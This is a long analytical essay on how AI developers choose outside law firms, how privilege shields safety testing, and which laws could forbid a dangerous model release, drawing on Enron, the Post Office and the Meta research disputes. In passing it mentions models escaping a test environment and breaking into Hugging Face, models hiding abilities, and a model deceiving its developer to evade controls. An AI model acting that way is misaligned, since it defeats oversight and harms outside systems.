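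Joseph Dilg, the firm's managing partner, defended the review before Congress in March 2002 (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *The Financial Collapse of Enron*, 2002). He said Watkins had not criticised the firm's legal work, so the firm was not reviewing itself. He also said the firm had told Enron about serious problems, but had advised against a further investigation because senior officers already knew of the main concerns and were dealing with them. Fastow had given up his interest in the partnerships, and Enron was closing the Raptors at a loss of more than $500 million. Graczyk's *Outside law firm probed complaints* reports that another partner, Max Hendrick, testified in 2006 that many of Watkins's concerns came from office gossip and footnotes in financial reports.

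The claim that the firm was not reviewing itself is the weakest, because Enron had asked it whether anyone else should look at deals it had helped to build, and an independent investigator would certainly have looked at the lawyers too. The argument about speed is better. Derrick told Congress that the new law firm and accountants Enron brought in that October needed several months. On that timetable, an independent inquiry started in August would have finished at about the time of the bankruptcy. By August all of the Raptor deals were complete except for the winding up, so even a perfect review would have come too late to prevent them. The lawyers had a better chance to prevent them in 1999 and 2000, when Enron still needed their opinions.

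In 2006 Vinson & Elkins paid $30 million to settle claims by Enron's bankruptcy estate, less than Enron had paid the firm in 2001 alone.

### What independence requires

The table sets out the main choices as they would apply to an AI developer that wants legal advice on a disputed release.

| Choice | What protects independence | How failure shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who picks the firm | Directors with no stake in the launch choose it or can veto the choice | The executive who wants the launch, or a general counsel who reports to that executive, picks a familiar firm |
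| Who instructs it | The firm answers to those directors and can call them without permission | Executives comment on drafts before the directors see anything |
| What it may answer | The firm can widen the question if the facts point elsewhere | The instructions leave out the subject of the complaint |
| Facts and experts | The firm can reach junior and former staff and hire its own engineers | The managers who made the decision supply most of the evidence |
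| Income | The client supplies a small part of the firm's income, and of the lead partner's | The lead partner's career depends on the client |
| Earlier work | The firm has never advised on the matter | The firm interviews its own lawyers as witnesses |

These protections can't easily replace one another. Vinson & Elkins spoke directly to Enron's audit committee in early October, but answered only a narrow question. The investigators also learned that the firm, rather than Enron, had selected the interviewees and the documents. That freedom did little good because the firm mainly interviewed senior people who had a stake in the deals.

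The wording of the question probably matters most, since it can defeat all the other protections even if nobody behaves badly. Suppose a researcher complains that a developer's tests could not have detected whether a new model helps people make a dangerous virus. The general counsel asks a law firm whether staff followed the company's written testing procedure, and tells it to take the test design as given. An honest, well-informed firm with no other business from the developer could then truthfully report that everyone followed the procedure, even if the researcher was right. Enron similarly told its lawyers to take Andersen's work as given.

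Narrow instructions are often sensible because investigating everything would be expensive. Under the Model Rules, a lawyer may limit the scope of the work if the limit is reasonable and the client gives informed consent. Clients can also consent to most conflicts of interest. Both rules protect the client from its lawyer, but they work badly when the people consenting on the company's behalf would prefer a gentle review. At Enron those people were Lay and Derrick. It would be safer for a committee of directors to decide whether to accept a conflict or a limit, at least if none of them had approved the decision under review.

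A firm that has done no earlier work on a model will be slower and easier to mislead than one that has advised on it for two years and knows whom to ask. One compromise is for the old firm to hand over its files and answer questions while a new firm reaches the conclusions, as Enron could have arranged in August 2001.

Dependence on fees is harder to judge from outside. Enron was reportedly Vinson & Elkins's largest client, but the firm had about 850 lawyers and could have survived without it. A firm-wide percentage can hide how much a few partners depend on a client, and one of the two partners whom the firm put on the Watkins review was in charge of the Enron relationship. Similar doubts arose at Global Crossing, a telecoms company that collapsed at about the same time. The New Republic's *Simpson Thacher Global Crossing Case Questions Legal Ethics* recounts that Simpson Thacher, the company's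 regular firm, carried out an "external review" after earning millions of dollars from the company.

### How lawyers come to see the client's side

Clients can capture lawyers through fees, but lawyers may also come to agree with their clients, in which case they will rarely want to refuse anything. In the early 1980s, the sociologist Robert Nelson interviewed 224 lawyers at four large Chicago firms. He reported in *Ideology, Practice, and Professional Autonomy* (1985) that only about 16% had ever turned down an assignment or potential work because it went against their personal values.

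This figure suggests that a typical partner at such a firm has little practice in refusing, but on its own it doesn't show capture. The firms' clients may seldom have asked for anything objectionable, or people who object to corporate work may not join corporate firms. The survey is also more than 40 years old and depends on what lawyers chose to tell an interviewer.

Langevoort (1993), in *Where Were the Lawyers?*, asked why lawyers keep turning up in large financial frauds. He drew on psychological research to argue that a lawyer who works closely with a client may, in good faith, miss warning signs that a stranger would see. He had no data on how often this happens, and he warned that scandals give a skewed impression of how common it is.

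Langevoort returned to the question in *Gatekeepers, Cultural Captives, or Knaves?* (2019) and put more weight on gradual change. A lawyer approves something slightly aggressive, finds a reason why it was acceptable, and judges the next request against the new standard. He cites a study by the economists Catherine Schrand and Sarah Zechman of companies that got into trouble with the SEC. The companies' accounting was typically aggressive but defensible at first and became indefensible only in later steps. That study is about managers, but a law firm that has worked on dozens of similar deals for a client could easily shift its standards in the same way.

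Laboratory evidence shows that people can become biased much faster than that. In a 1995 experiment, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the file from a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, in which the injured rider sought $100,000. One student in each pair played the rider and the other the driver. Each privately guessed what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy, and then the pair tried to settle. When students learned their roles before reading the file, the riders' guesses were about $18,600 higher on average than the drivers', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles only after reading, the gap was about $6,900 and 6% of pairs failed to settle. Both groups read the same facts and had the same incentive to be accurate, so most of the bias seems to have come from knowing their side while they read the file.

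In a follow-up two years later, the researchers asked some students to list the weaknesses in their own side's case before guessing. This cut the gap from about $22,000 to under $5,000. The result may not hold for partners who have served a client for ten years, since they may be more skilled at seeing both sides, or more committed to one, than students playing a role for an hour. Still, it suggests some simple precautions. A board could ask a firm to set out the best case against a release before giving its opinion, and could avoid telling the firm which answer the executives want.

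Professional identity may also matter. Langevoort describes an experiment in which bankers cheated more after researchers reminded them that they were bankers. He knew of no equivalent test with lawyers, and a later attempt to replicate the result with bankers in other countries failed, so the experiment is weak evidence here.

All of this assumes that captured lawyers don't realise what is happening, and Langevoort himself has doubts about that. Two British researchers, Steven Vaughan and Emma Oakley, interviewed lawyers at elite London firms, who said frankly that they would not help a client break the law but otherwise saw little place for ethics in their work, because the client was in charge. Langevoort also suspects that clients detect how cautious different lawyers are and hire the ones who suit them. A company can help by bringing in people who have not seen the file before if lawyers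 fail because they can't see the problem. But if they don't think the problem is theirs, a new firm will behave like the old one unless somebody instructs it to look at the public danger.

### The Post Office lawyers

The British Post Office case shows that capture can happen without large fees or complicated finance. From 1999 the state-owned company used Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon sometimes reported shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office could bring its own criminal prosecutions, and it used Horizon's figures to win convictions against hundreds of the people who ran its branches.

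One outside lawyer did give the Post Office the kind of candid advice a company should want. In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister at Cartwright King, a firm that handled prosecutions for the Post Office, advised it that its main expert witness, a Fujitsu engineer, had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. Clarke wrote that the Post Office should not use him as an expert again.

The Post Office then asked Cartwright King to work out which earlier convictions might be unsafe, though the firm had brought some of those cases itself. It also hired a senior barrister, Brian Altman, to check the review, and he found the process fundamentally sound. Clarke's advice did not reach the convicted branch managers until late 2020. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024.

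The law professor Richard Moorhead has studied the lawyers' part in the Post Office scandal, at first with Karen Nokes and Rebecca Helm. His 2024 Hamlyn Lectures, *Frail Professionalism*, attribute it mainly to a weakness in how lawyers ordinarily understand their job, and less to a few rogues. The hiring decisions of 2013 fit that view. The firm already knew the files, as Vinson & Elkins had known Enron's Raptors, so choosing it must have looked efficient. Unlike Enron, the Post Office added a second lawyer to check the first, but he also worked for the Post Office and was reviewing a process it had already designed.

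### How AI developers choose firms

OpenAI is the developer whose hiring is best known. The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Expands Roster of Top Law Firms for High-stakes Lawsuits, Deals* (2026) counts more than a dozen of the largest American firms among its outside counsel, and names these:

- Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz has handled fundraising deals and helped to defeat Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's non-profit mission. OpenAI has reportedly also chosen it, with Cooley, for a share offering.
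- Latham & Watkins arranged a $4 billion credit line and defends copyright cases.
- Morrison Foerster worked on the Musk case, and it defends copyright cases too, as does Keker, Van Nest & Peters.
- Munger, Tolles & Olson is defending a trade secrets claim by Musk's company xAI.
- Wilson Sonsini is defending a claim that ChatGPT practised law without a licence.

Every item on the list is a lawsuit or a deal, and none is advice on whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI may well get such advice from one of these firms or another, but that work would not normally become public. The company did not respond to questions about its spending on lawyers, so outsiders can't estimate how much any firm depends on OpenAI.

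OpenAI's staff lawyers choose firms mainly for their expertise, but also consider "cultural and interaction" fit, Chang told Bloomberg Law. Most companies probably do the same, and there are good reasons to hire people one can work with. But a company that chooses this way can unintentionally end up with lawyers who rarely object. Chang mentions no role for independent directors in the choice. Their absence is normal when hiring for lawsuits and financing, but would matter much more for a review of a disputed release.

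The long list may be reassuring, because a firm with a small share of the client's business has less to lose by objecting. In the earlier invented example, refusing a $20 million client cost the firm an expected $6 million when replacement was slow. If twelve firms split the same business equally, each stands to lose about $1.7 million. Even if the client is 90% likely to drop a firm that refuses, the expected cost of refusing is about $1.5 million.

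The other reading is that the developer has eleven firms left, all of which already know the company. Suppose that, with less at stake, each would refuse a bad request with 90% probability instead of the 80% assumed earlier. The developer would still find a willing firm about two times in three. Lehman Brothers found an English firm to write an opinion on an accounting device when no American firm would.

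The calculation overstates how easily OpenAI could switch firms, since copyright litigators can't replace securities lawyers and perhaps only two or three of the firms could advise on a given question. But dividing the work also means that each firm knows only part of what the company is doing. *Cops, Counsel, and Entrepreneurs* (2000), a study by Nelson and Laura Beth Nielsen, reports that outside firms had largely stopped being general advisers and now did specialised work one case at a time. A firm in that position may be willing to object to a reckless launch but never hear about it.

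Enron shows why a long list of law firms should not be very reassuring. It named more than 400 firms in its bankruptcy filings but kept returning to a few of them for difficult deals. A congressional report on its taxes found that it "picked from the same small pool of outside advisers", according to The Lawyer's *Congress slams Enron advisers over tax*. Advisers not working for Enron on a deal sometimes worked for the other side. A second firm, Andrews & Kurth, gradually became Enron's first choice for one type of entity deal. Batson found evidence that this firm, too, had doubts about the deals but kept writing opinions.

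Easy replacement seems the more important effect for AI releases, because the developer can proceed without any firm's approval and a single refusal changes little. Refusals would matter more if the developer required its general counsel to tell independent directors whenever a firm declines to give an opinion, or whenever the company consults a second firm on the same question. Each firm would still be free to object because it has little at stake, and the company could no longer replace an objecting firm without the directors knowing.

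A law firm might depend on the AI industry as a whole even if it doesn't depend on any one company. Wilson Sonsini, which is defending OpenAI, also helped design Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and worked on the company's share offering. Such a firm can afford to lose one AI client, but it would lose much more money if all of them came to know it as the firm that tries to stop launches.

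## Gathering safety facts under legal privilege

A developer's engineers, or outside testers under an ordinary contract, can investigate what a model can do or what went wrong in an incident. Their results are business records, which anyone who later sues the company can usually demand. But if the developer's law firm hires and directs the testers, the company can claim attorney-client privilege or work-product protection for what they write. Secrecy may make the company more willing to look for problems, but it may also keep the findings from the people who could fix them.

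### How a company puts testing under privilege

Lawyers sometimes need an expert to help them understand a client's situation. In United States v. Kovel (1961), a federal appeals court held that privilege could cover a client's conversations with an accountant who was helping the client's lawyer. Companies now rely on the same rule when hackers break into their computers and they need security experts to find out how. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, describe the usual procedure. An AI developer whose model had, say, deleted a customer's files could follow much the same steps:

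1. The developer asks outside counsel a legal question, such as whether the customer can sue. Work-product protection requires a lawsuit that the developer can reasonably foresee, so it helps to have a particular one in mind.
2. The law firm hires the testers, usually through a three-way contract with the developer. The contract says that their job is to help the firm give legal advice. Many lawyers prefer testers who have never worked for the client, and some tell the client to pay from its legal budget.
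3. The firm decides what the testers will examine, and joins any substantive conversation between them and the developer's engineers.
4. The testers report to the firm, which may ask for changes or summarise the findings in a memo of its own. Only a small group of decision-makers sees the result.
5. The engineers run a separate business inquiry to repair the fault. Its documents are not privileged.

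The fifth step, a separate inquiry that is not done for the lawyers, makes the arrangement look harmless because the engineers still learn what they need to know. The retailer Target ran two inquiries after a data breach, and in 2015 a judge let it withhold the one done for its lawyers. Target ran the other only because the payment card companies required it. Almost all the lawyers Schwarcz and colleagues asked said that running two inquiries was uncommon, and some called it too expensive. When a company skips the separate inquiry, the lawyers' inquiry may be the only thorough one.

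A company can hire investigators through its lawyers and still have to hand over their report. In 2019 a hacker took the personal data of 100 million customers of the bank Capital One. The day after discovering the breach, the bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and together they brought in the security company Mandiant to work at the firm's direction. A federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report because the bank had not shown that the report would have been different without the prospect of a lawsuit. Mandiant already had a contract with Capital One before the breach, and the report had gone to technical staff and managers as well as lawyers.

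A company can strengthen its claim to privilege by hiring testers who don't know its systems and by showing the report to fewer people, but both choices make the report less useful for fixing problems.

The privilege claim is even weaker for tests that a company runs before anything has gone wrong. The company can seldom foresee a lawsuit at that stage and usually has ordinary business reasons to test. The health insurer Premera tried to withhold security audits from before its 2015 breach, noting that lawyers had supervised them. The judge rejected the claim, calling the audits "normal business functions." By the same reasoning, a developer probably could not shield the danger tests it runs before every launch, even if a law required them. It would have a better chance with an assessment that a lawyer commissions solely to judge whether a model complies with a particular statute. The restaurant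 chain Arby's won protection for a roughly similar assessment in 2019.

### The case for privilege

Upjohn v. United States (1981) is the leading American case on privilege for company investigations. In 1976 the drug company Upjohn learned that a foreign subsidiary had paid government officials to get business. Its general counsel and outside lawyers sent managers a confidential questionnaire and interviewed them and other staff. The tax authorities demanded the answers. A lower court had limited privilege to the senior people who controlled the company's response to legal advice. The Supreme Court rejected that limit because junior and middle-ranking employees often have the facts the lawyer needs.

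A safety researcher at an AI developer may be the only person who knows that a test failed, and may speak more freely to a lawyer if the conversation will stay out of court. The lawyer can then warn the company in time for it to act.

Upjohn protects what the employee said to the lawyer, but not the underlying facts. In a later lawsuit, the researcher could refuse to repeat the conversation but would still have to say whether the test failed.

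Business groups argue that companies need to know in advance what will stay confidential. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) describes ordinary legal work on internal documents, such as flagging a sentence that presents one employee's speculation as the company's conclusion. The groups fear that if courts treat such advice as concealment, companies will stop asking for it.

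One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues about a cyberattack in which the chief executive learned that the IT director's computer was infected and immediately concluded that the hackers had come in through it. Timestamps later showed that the attack had started earlier. A report written on the first day might have given a future plaintiff a false but convincing story. AI safety tests can lead to similar mistakes. For example, a model may seem to have hidden its abilities when the testing software was actually broken.

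The more ambitious argument is that companies will run more tests if nobody can use the results against them. This is plausible, but they may also be less likely to fix the faults they find. Suppose 100 developers each have a model with the same undiscovered fault. Without privilege, 60 test for it and 50 of those fix it, partly because an ignored warning would look terrible in court. With privilege, 90 test for it but only 45 fix it. Testing has gone up by half, but five fewer models get fixed, so the public is slightly worse off. With these invented numbers, privilege helps only if more than 50 of the 90 developers fix the fault.

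### What breach lawyers did with the findings

Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed 69 lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others between 2020 and 2022. The researchers reached lawyers at 70% of the law firms that had relationships with more than two major cyber insurers. The interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes, and the researchers took notes because recording made people uncomfortable.

None of the 23 lawyers in the sample always encouraged the investigators to write a final report, and about half told them not to as a standard practice. One investigator guessed that lawyers asked for a formal report in less than 5% of cases. The Capital One ruling had made many lawyers more cautious. One said that about three quarters of his cases had produced a written report before the ruling, and that at least three quarters now did not. (The law firm that reviewed Sam Altman's dismissal from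 OpenAI reportedly also delivered its findings orally.)

Several lawyers said they were least likely to want a report when the client's security had been extremely poor. Those clients were therefore the least likely to have a record to learn from, even though they had the most to learn.

Lawyers also avoided putting recommendations in writing. One gave the example of investigators with nine ideas for improving a client's security. If the client adopted three and then suffered an attack that one of the other six would have stopped, the list would help anyone who sued the client. So the lawyer told the investigators to leave the list out of the report. Other lawyers said they gave such advice orally and that this was enough. Investigators disagreed, because staff leave, lawyers garble technical details, and IT departments find it harder to ask management for money without a document.

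The testers had their own reasons not to object, since a few law firms control much of this work. One investigator said that those firms, rather than the hacked company, were the most important client. This is an indirect form of capture, in which the expert depends on the lawyer.

The study can't show how common these practices are, as its authors acknowledge, and investigators who sell reports have an interest in saying that reports matter. The study also left out in-house lawyers, who might have described more of the fixes that followed an oral briefing. Still, the lawyers had little reason to make their own habits sound worse than they were.

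The study also bears on the claim that privilege encourages testing. Tests before a breach are rarely privileged, yet most interviewees thought that this did little to discourage companies from running them. It did affect how the results were written up. Some lawyers removed alarming language from security assessments, and one kept a particularly bad assessment in draft permanently. However, companies have their own reasons to prevent a breach, because it would hurt them. A developer whose model might hurt strangers has weaker reasons to test, so fear of lawsuits could discourage it more. The argument for privilege may therefore be stronger for AI than for computer security, though nobody seems to have measured this.

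### Separating the analysis from the evidence

As a remedy, Schwarcz and colleagues propose a new privilege that would cover a company's response to a breach whether or not a lawyer took part. It would protect even frank messages among technical staff. The company could share the material with insurers, auditors and regulators without losing the protection. In return, it would have to disclose specified facts about the breach. In the most ambitious version, software would automatically preserve logs and other evidence, and people who sue could obtain them.

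American hospitals already work under a similar rule. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets them send analyses of medical errors to a specialised safety organisation in confidence, while courts can still obtain the patient's medical record.

For AI, the equivalent would be to protect the analysis of why a model caused harm, but require the developer to disclose which version was running, what it did and what earlier tests had found. Engineers could write a candid report without involving a lawyer, and the developer couldn't use that report to hide the evidence. The proposal doesn't protect tests run before the incident, because the interviews gave little sign that companies needed protection to encourage testing. If AI developers do need it, this part of the proposal would have to change.

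### The Meta research dispute

The breach lawyers were mostly dealing with findings that already existed. At Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, the dispute is about whether lawyers interfered with the research itself. It concerns social media and teenagers, not AI models, but AI developers also employ researchers who may find that a product is dangerous, and lawyers who worry about what those researchers write down.

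The crime-fraud exception removes privilege when a client uses legal advice to further a crime or fraud. The side that wants the documents can invoke the exception without proving the crime. In Washington, DC, it must show probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the exception applies. Federal courts in California are stricter and require it to show that the exception more likely than not applies.

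By October 2022 Meta was facing a large group of federal lawsuits in California over harm to young users. The District of Columbia sued separately a year later, accusing Meta of violating consumer protection law. Meta handed over four documents in that case, dated between November 2022 and July 2023, then demanded them back, claiming they were privileged. The documents are messages in which Meta researchers tell each other what lawyers had advised. According to the Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, the advice included the words "remove", "block" and "limit". The District recalled that the advice in the first two documents came from outside counsel.

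In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams ruled for the District. She stressed that the lawyers gave the advice when Meta was already being sued, and found probable cause to believe that Meta had used it to "obfuscate its potential liability". The DC version of the exception also covers misconduct that is incompatible with a fair court process but not strictly a crime or fraud. Williams quoted Elihu Root's line about telling clients that they are damned fools, and thought that Meta's lawyers had done something closer to the opposite. She did not decide whether Meta had committed any misconduct. Meta called the discussions routine and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025).

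Meta asked Williams to reconsider, but she refused in early January 2026 and accused the company of "sleight of hand" in how it now described the messages (Curley, 2026, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*). Within two weeks, two California judges had reviewed the same four documents and reached the opposite conclusion.

The first was Peter Kang, the magistrate judge handling evidence in the federal lawsuits. He accepted that privilege would not protect advice to destroy evidence, but did not think this had happened. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) goes through his reasoning document by document.

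| Document | How the DC judge described it | What the California federal judge found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | Advice to remove parts of research showing that Meta knew teenagers were vulnerable, because government investigators could use them | Staff discussed changing a study proposal but in the end kept the language |
| 3 | Lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenage mental health because of lawsuits | Staff discussed redesigning a study, and the earlier versions survive |
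| 4 | Legal advice about a presentation to executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content | Lawyers suggested edits and the slides changed, but the earlier versions survive |

Kang ordered Meta to produce the versions from before and after the advice so the plaintiffs could compare them. If the earlier versions did not exist, the plaintiffs could ask again. Three days later, the Los Angeles court hearing the state lawsuits also refused to apply the exception. The Chamber and NetChoice quote its ruling as allowing lawyers to advise in confidence on what a client researches next, how it describes the research and whether it publishes, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation.

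The disagreement comes partly from the different legal tests and partly from the evidence. Kang relied on sworn statements from the employees, which Williams had declined to consider. Kang seems to have had the better record on the narrow question of whether Meta destroyed evidence.

Later rulings have not settled the matter. In May 2026 Kang again held that in-house lawyers' advice to alter a slide deck was privileged, but ordered Meta to produce the original deck, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026). In July the DC Court of Appeals denied Meta's petition against Williams's orders. According to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), the court would have intervened only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" her conclusion. That test is very hard to meet,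 so the decision does not mean that the appeal judges agreed with her.

In August, federal trial judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved a $17.1 billion settlement between Meta and 29 states. At the hearing, she raised concerns about Meta's handling of privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The following month, a federal judge told Meta to review its privilege claims on 300 documents again, which does not itself mean the claims were wrong. The plaintiffs had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse", and their evidence included Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", lawyers' shorthand for attorney-client privilege (Law360, *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*).

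The California approach leaves a large safety gap because it does nothing about studies that lawyers talked the company out of running. It works well for a document that somebody changed, since a court can compare the versions, but a study that was never run leaves nothing to compare.

The fourth document, a slide deck for Meta's executives, shows a different problem. Plaintiffs can now read both versions, but executives who saw only the edited one would have had to base their decisions on it. The edits may have been harmless, or may even have made the slides more accurate. But the court's test doesn't cover whether the people in charge learned of the danger in time.

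### When the AI industry claims privilege

AI developers have had privilege disputes too, mostly in copyright cases. In Kadrey v. Meta, authors accuse Meta of using pirated books to train its AI models. The trial judge, Chhabria (2025), ordered Meta to give him disputed documents so he could check privately whether the crime-fraud exception applied. Later that year a magistrate judge in the case, Hixson (2025), refused to apply the exception to a document from after the alleged crime. The authors had cited no authority for applying it to a crime that was already complete.

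Under this timing rule, the exception would usually not cover a lawyer's notes on a past incident, but it would cover advice given during a continuing deception. The exception also requires unlawful or deceptive conduct. If a developer recklessly releases a model without breaking any law or misleading anyone, its legal advice stays privileged however dangerous the model is. The exception may apply, however, if the developer tells customers that the model passed a test it failed.

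OpenAI's dispute was about more ordinary privilege claims. Authors who sued it wanted to know why it had deleted two collections of pirated books, and OpenAI withheld messages posted in the internal Slack channels where staff had discussed the deletion. In November 2025 the magistrate judge Ona Wang read the messages and found that most were not privileged, because nobody in them was asking for legal advice. In one group of messages, a lawyer had only suggested a new name for the channel. Wang held that a channel does not become privileged just because a lawyer told staff to set it up or received copies of the messages. OpenAI said it would appeal.

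Engineers on a safety team could easily make the same mistake by adding a lawyer to a conversation about an embarrassing test result and marking it privileged. If the discussion is really about whether to retrain the model, the label probably won't keep it out of court. But staff tend not to forward things marked privileged, so colleagues may well never see the discussion.

### Tobacco lawyers and scientific research

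For decades, the American cigarette companies went much further. In United States v. Philip Morris (2006), the federal judge Gladys Kessler found after a nine-month trial that they had defrauded the public about the dangers of smoking. An appeals court upheld most of her decision in 2009.

Kessler found that lawyers played a central part in the fraud. She wrote that "they directed scientists as to what research they should and should not undertake". The industry's joint research body had a scientific board to choose projects, but it also paid for "special projects" that lawyers picked because the results might help in court. Lawyers also checked research papers before publication. At Brown & Williamson, they routed sensitive research from related companies abroad through lawyers so that the company could claim privilege over it. Kessler called some of the industry's privilege claims baseless.

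No court has made findings like these about Meta, and a few months of lawyers' comments on studies is very different from a fifty-year fraud. But the tobacco case shows what can happen when lawyers preparing for lawsuits also control the research budget. Any study could be used as evidence in court, and the easiest way to avoid creating damaging evidence is not to do the study.

The tobacco case is also a warning against relying too much on informed executives. Senior people in the industry knew about the hazard, but privilege helped to hide it from smokers, courts and regulators, who might have forced them to act. An AI developer that fully informs its own board but tells nobody else has solved only part of the problem.

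### Signs that the secrecy is about law

Suppose outside testers working for a law firm find that a new model gives useful help with making a dangerous virus in 12 out of 100 attempts. The facts are the number, the method and how sure the testers are. The legal analysis covers what those facts mean for the developer, such as whether a statute requires a report or whether an earlier public statement is now false. There is a good case for keeping the legal analysis privileged. But if the people deciding on the release receive a memo that says only that the results "present manageable litigation risk", the facts are being kept from them under privilege.

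A director or an outside reviewer could look for these signs that the developer is keeping the two apart:

- The release decision-makers get the 12 out of 100 figure before they decide, in the testers' own words, and can question the testers directly.
- The developer would have run the test anyway. Lawyers can add tests that they need for their advice, but the head of safety has to agree before anyone cancels or narrows one.
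- The engineers receive the recommended fixes in writing, and somebody records why the developer rejected any of them.
- Lawyers' edits correct errors or remove amateur legal conclusions such as "this is negligent". The researchers can refuse a change that they think makes the result misleading, and the developer keeps the earlier draft.
- When a regulator asks what the test found, the developer gives the result and withholds only the legal advice about it.

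The second sign is probably the hardest to fake, because a developer with a regular testing schedule has to explain a missing test. The fourth is the easiest, because a lawyer who changes "the model helps users make a virus" to "the model may provide some relevant information" can say that the new sentence is more careful, and it may be. To check, someone can ask the researcher who ran the test whether a reader of the new sentence would still expect 12 successes in 100.

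## What legal advice can forbid, and how it becomes an excuse

Once a law firm has the facts about a model, it can tell the developer whether any law forbids releasing it. As of December 2026, American law usually allows a release as long as the developer keeps its published promises and describes the model truthfully. European law is somewhat more restrictive.

### The laws a lawyer could cite

| Law | Effect on a dangerous release | Maximum penalty |
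| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Requires disclosure, and makes the developer follow its own safety framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (in force from 1 January 2027) | Much the same | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | Makes the developer assess and reduce serious risks, and lets regulators restrict or withdraw a model | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
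| Product liability and negligence | Make the developer pay people its model injures | No fixed limit |
| Consumer protection law | Forbids unfair or deceptive conduct, which courts can order a company to stop | Varies, often thousands of dollars per violation |

SB 53 (archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. By the time they launch a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results, but the act does not forbid them to release a model with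 alarming results.

The act does require these developers to comply with their own frameworks. If a company promises in its framework to apply certain safeguards to any model that helps people make viruses, releasing such a model without them is illegal, and a lawyer can tell the company so. But the company writes the framework, so it largely decides what its lawyers can forbid. A cautious lawyer may even advise it to promise less. The company can also loosen the framework later, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Lawyers could argue about whether that allows a company to drop a safeguard and release a model the next day.

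The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk gives a lawyer a stronger basis for objecting, although it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. SB 53's incident reporting rule is narrower than it looks. Most kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. The remaining kind is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. According to a California Assembly analysis, late changes to the bill limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A lawyer could honestly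 conclude that a break-in that injured nobody falls outside every category.

New York's RAISE Act closely follows SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that amendments in March 2026 cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to the figures in the table. But according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's financial regulator gained broad power to write and enforce rules under the act, so lawyers there may have more to cite later.

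Both states came close to enacting a direct ban. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California's legislature passed a similar ban in 2024, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. Under either bill, a lawyer could have told a client that a release was illegal because it was reckless. Proving that a risk was unreasonable would have been hard, but the lawyer would at least have had to ask about the danger itself.

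The EU AI Act comes closest to such a ban. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce "systemic" risks such as help with weapons, and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. If it has serious grounds for concern about a model, it can require changes or restrict the model's sale in Europe. Several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have also signed a voluntary code under which they go ahead with a model only after judging its systemic risks acceptable. The company judges first, but a regulator can challenge its judgment. A European lawyer can therefore tell a developer that its mitigations are legally inadequate, which an American lawyer can rarely do unless the developer has promised more than American law requires.

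Product liability law makes companies pay for injuries from defective products, and negligence law does the same for injuries from carelessness. Neither requires a company to get permission before a launch. American courts are still working out how to apply product liability to software. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue the maker of a chatbot app over her son's suicide, treating the app as a product for some of her claims. New EU rules that apply from 9 December 2026 explicitly count software as a product.

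### The investigations of 2026

American consumer protection law is vaguer than the AI statutes and could reach further. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair" conduct, which includes causing substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. Some reckless releases could fit that description. But the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It has to get an order first, and each violation of the order then costs the company more than $50,000.

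In October 2026 the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It later demanded that Anthropic executives testify. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) describes 50-page demands for documents on matters such as security incidents and marketing. Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design. California's attorney general has also subpoenaed OpenAI over hacking risks, including the Hugging Face break-in. Investigators may soon read whatever a company writes about its next launch, which gives its lawyer a good practical argument for delay even though the investigation itself forbids nothing.

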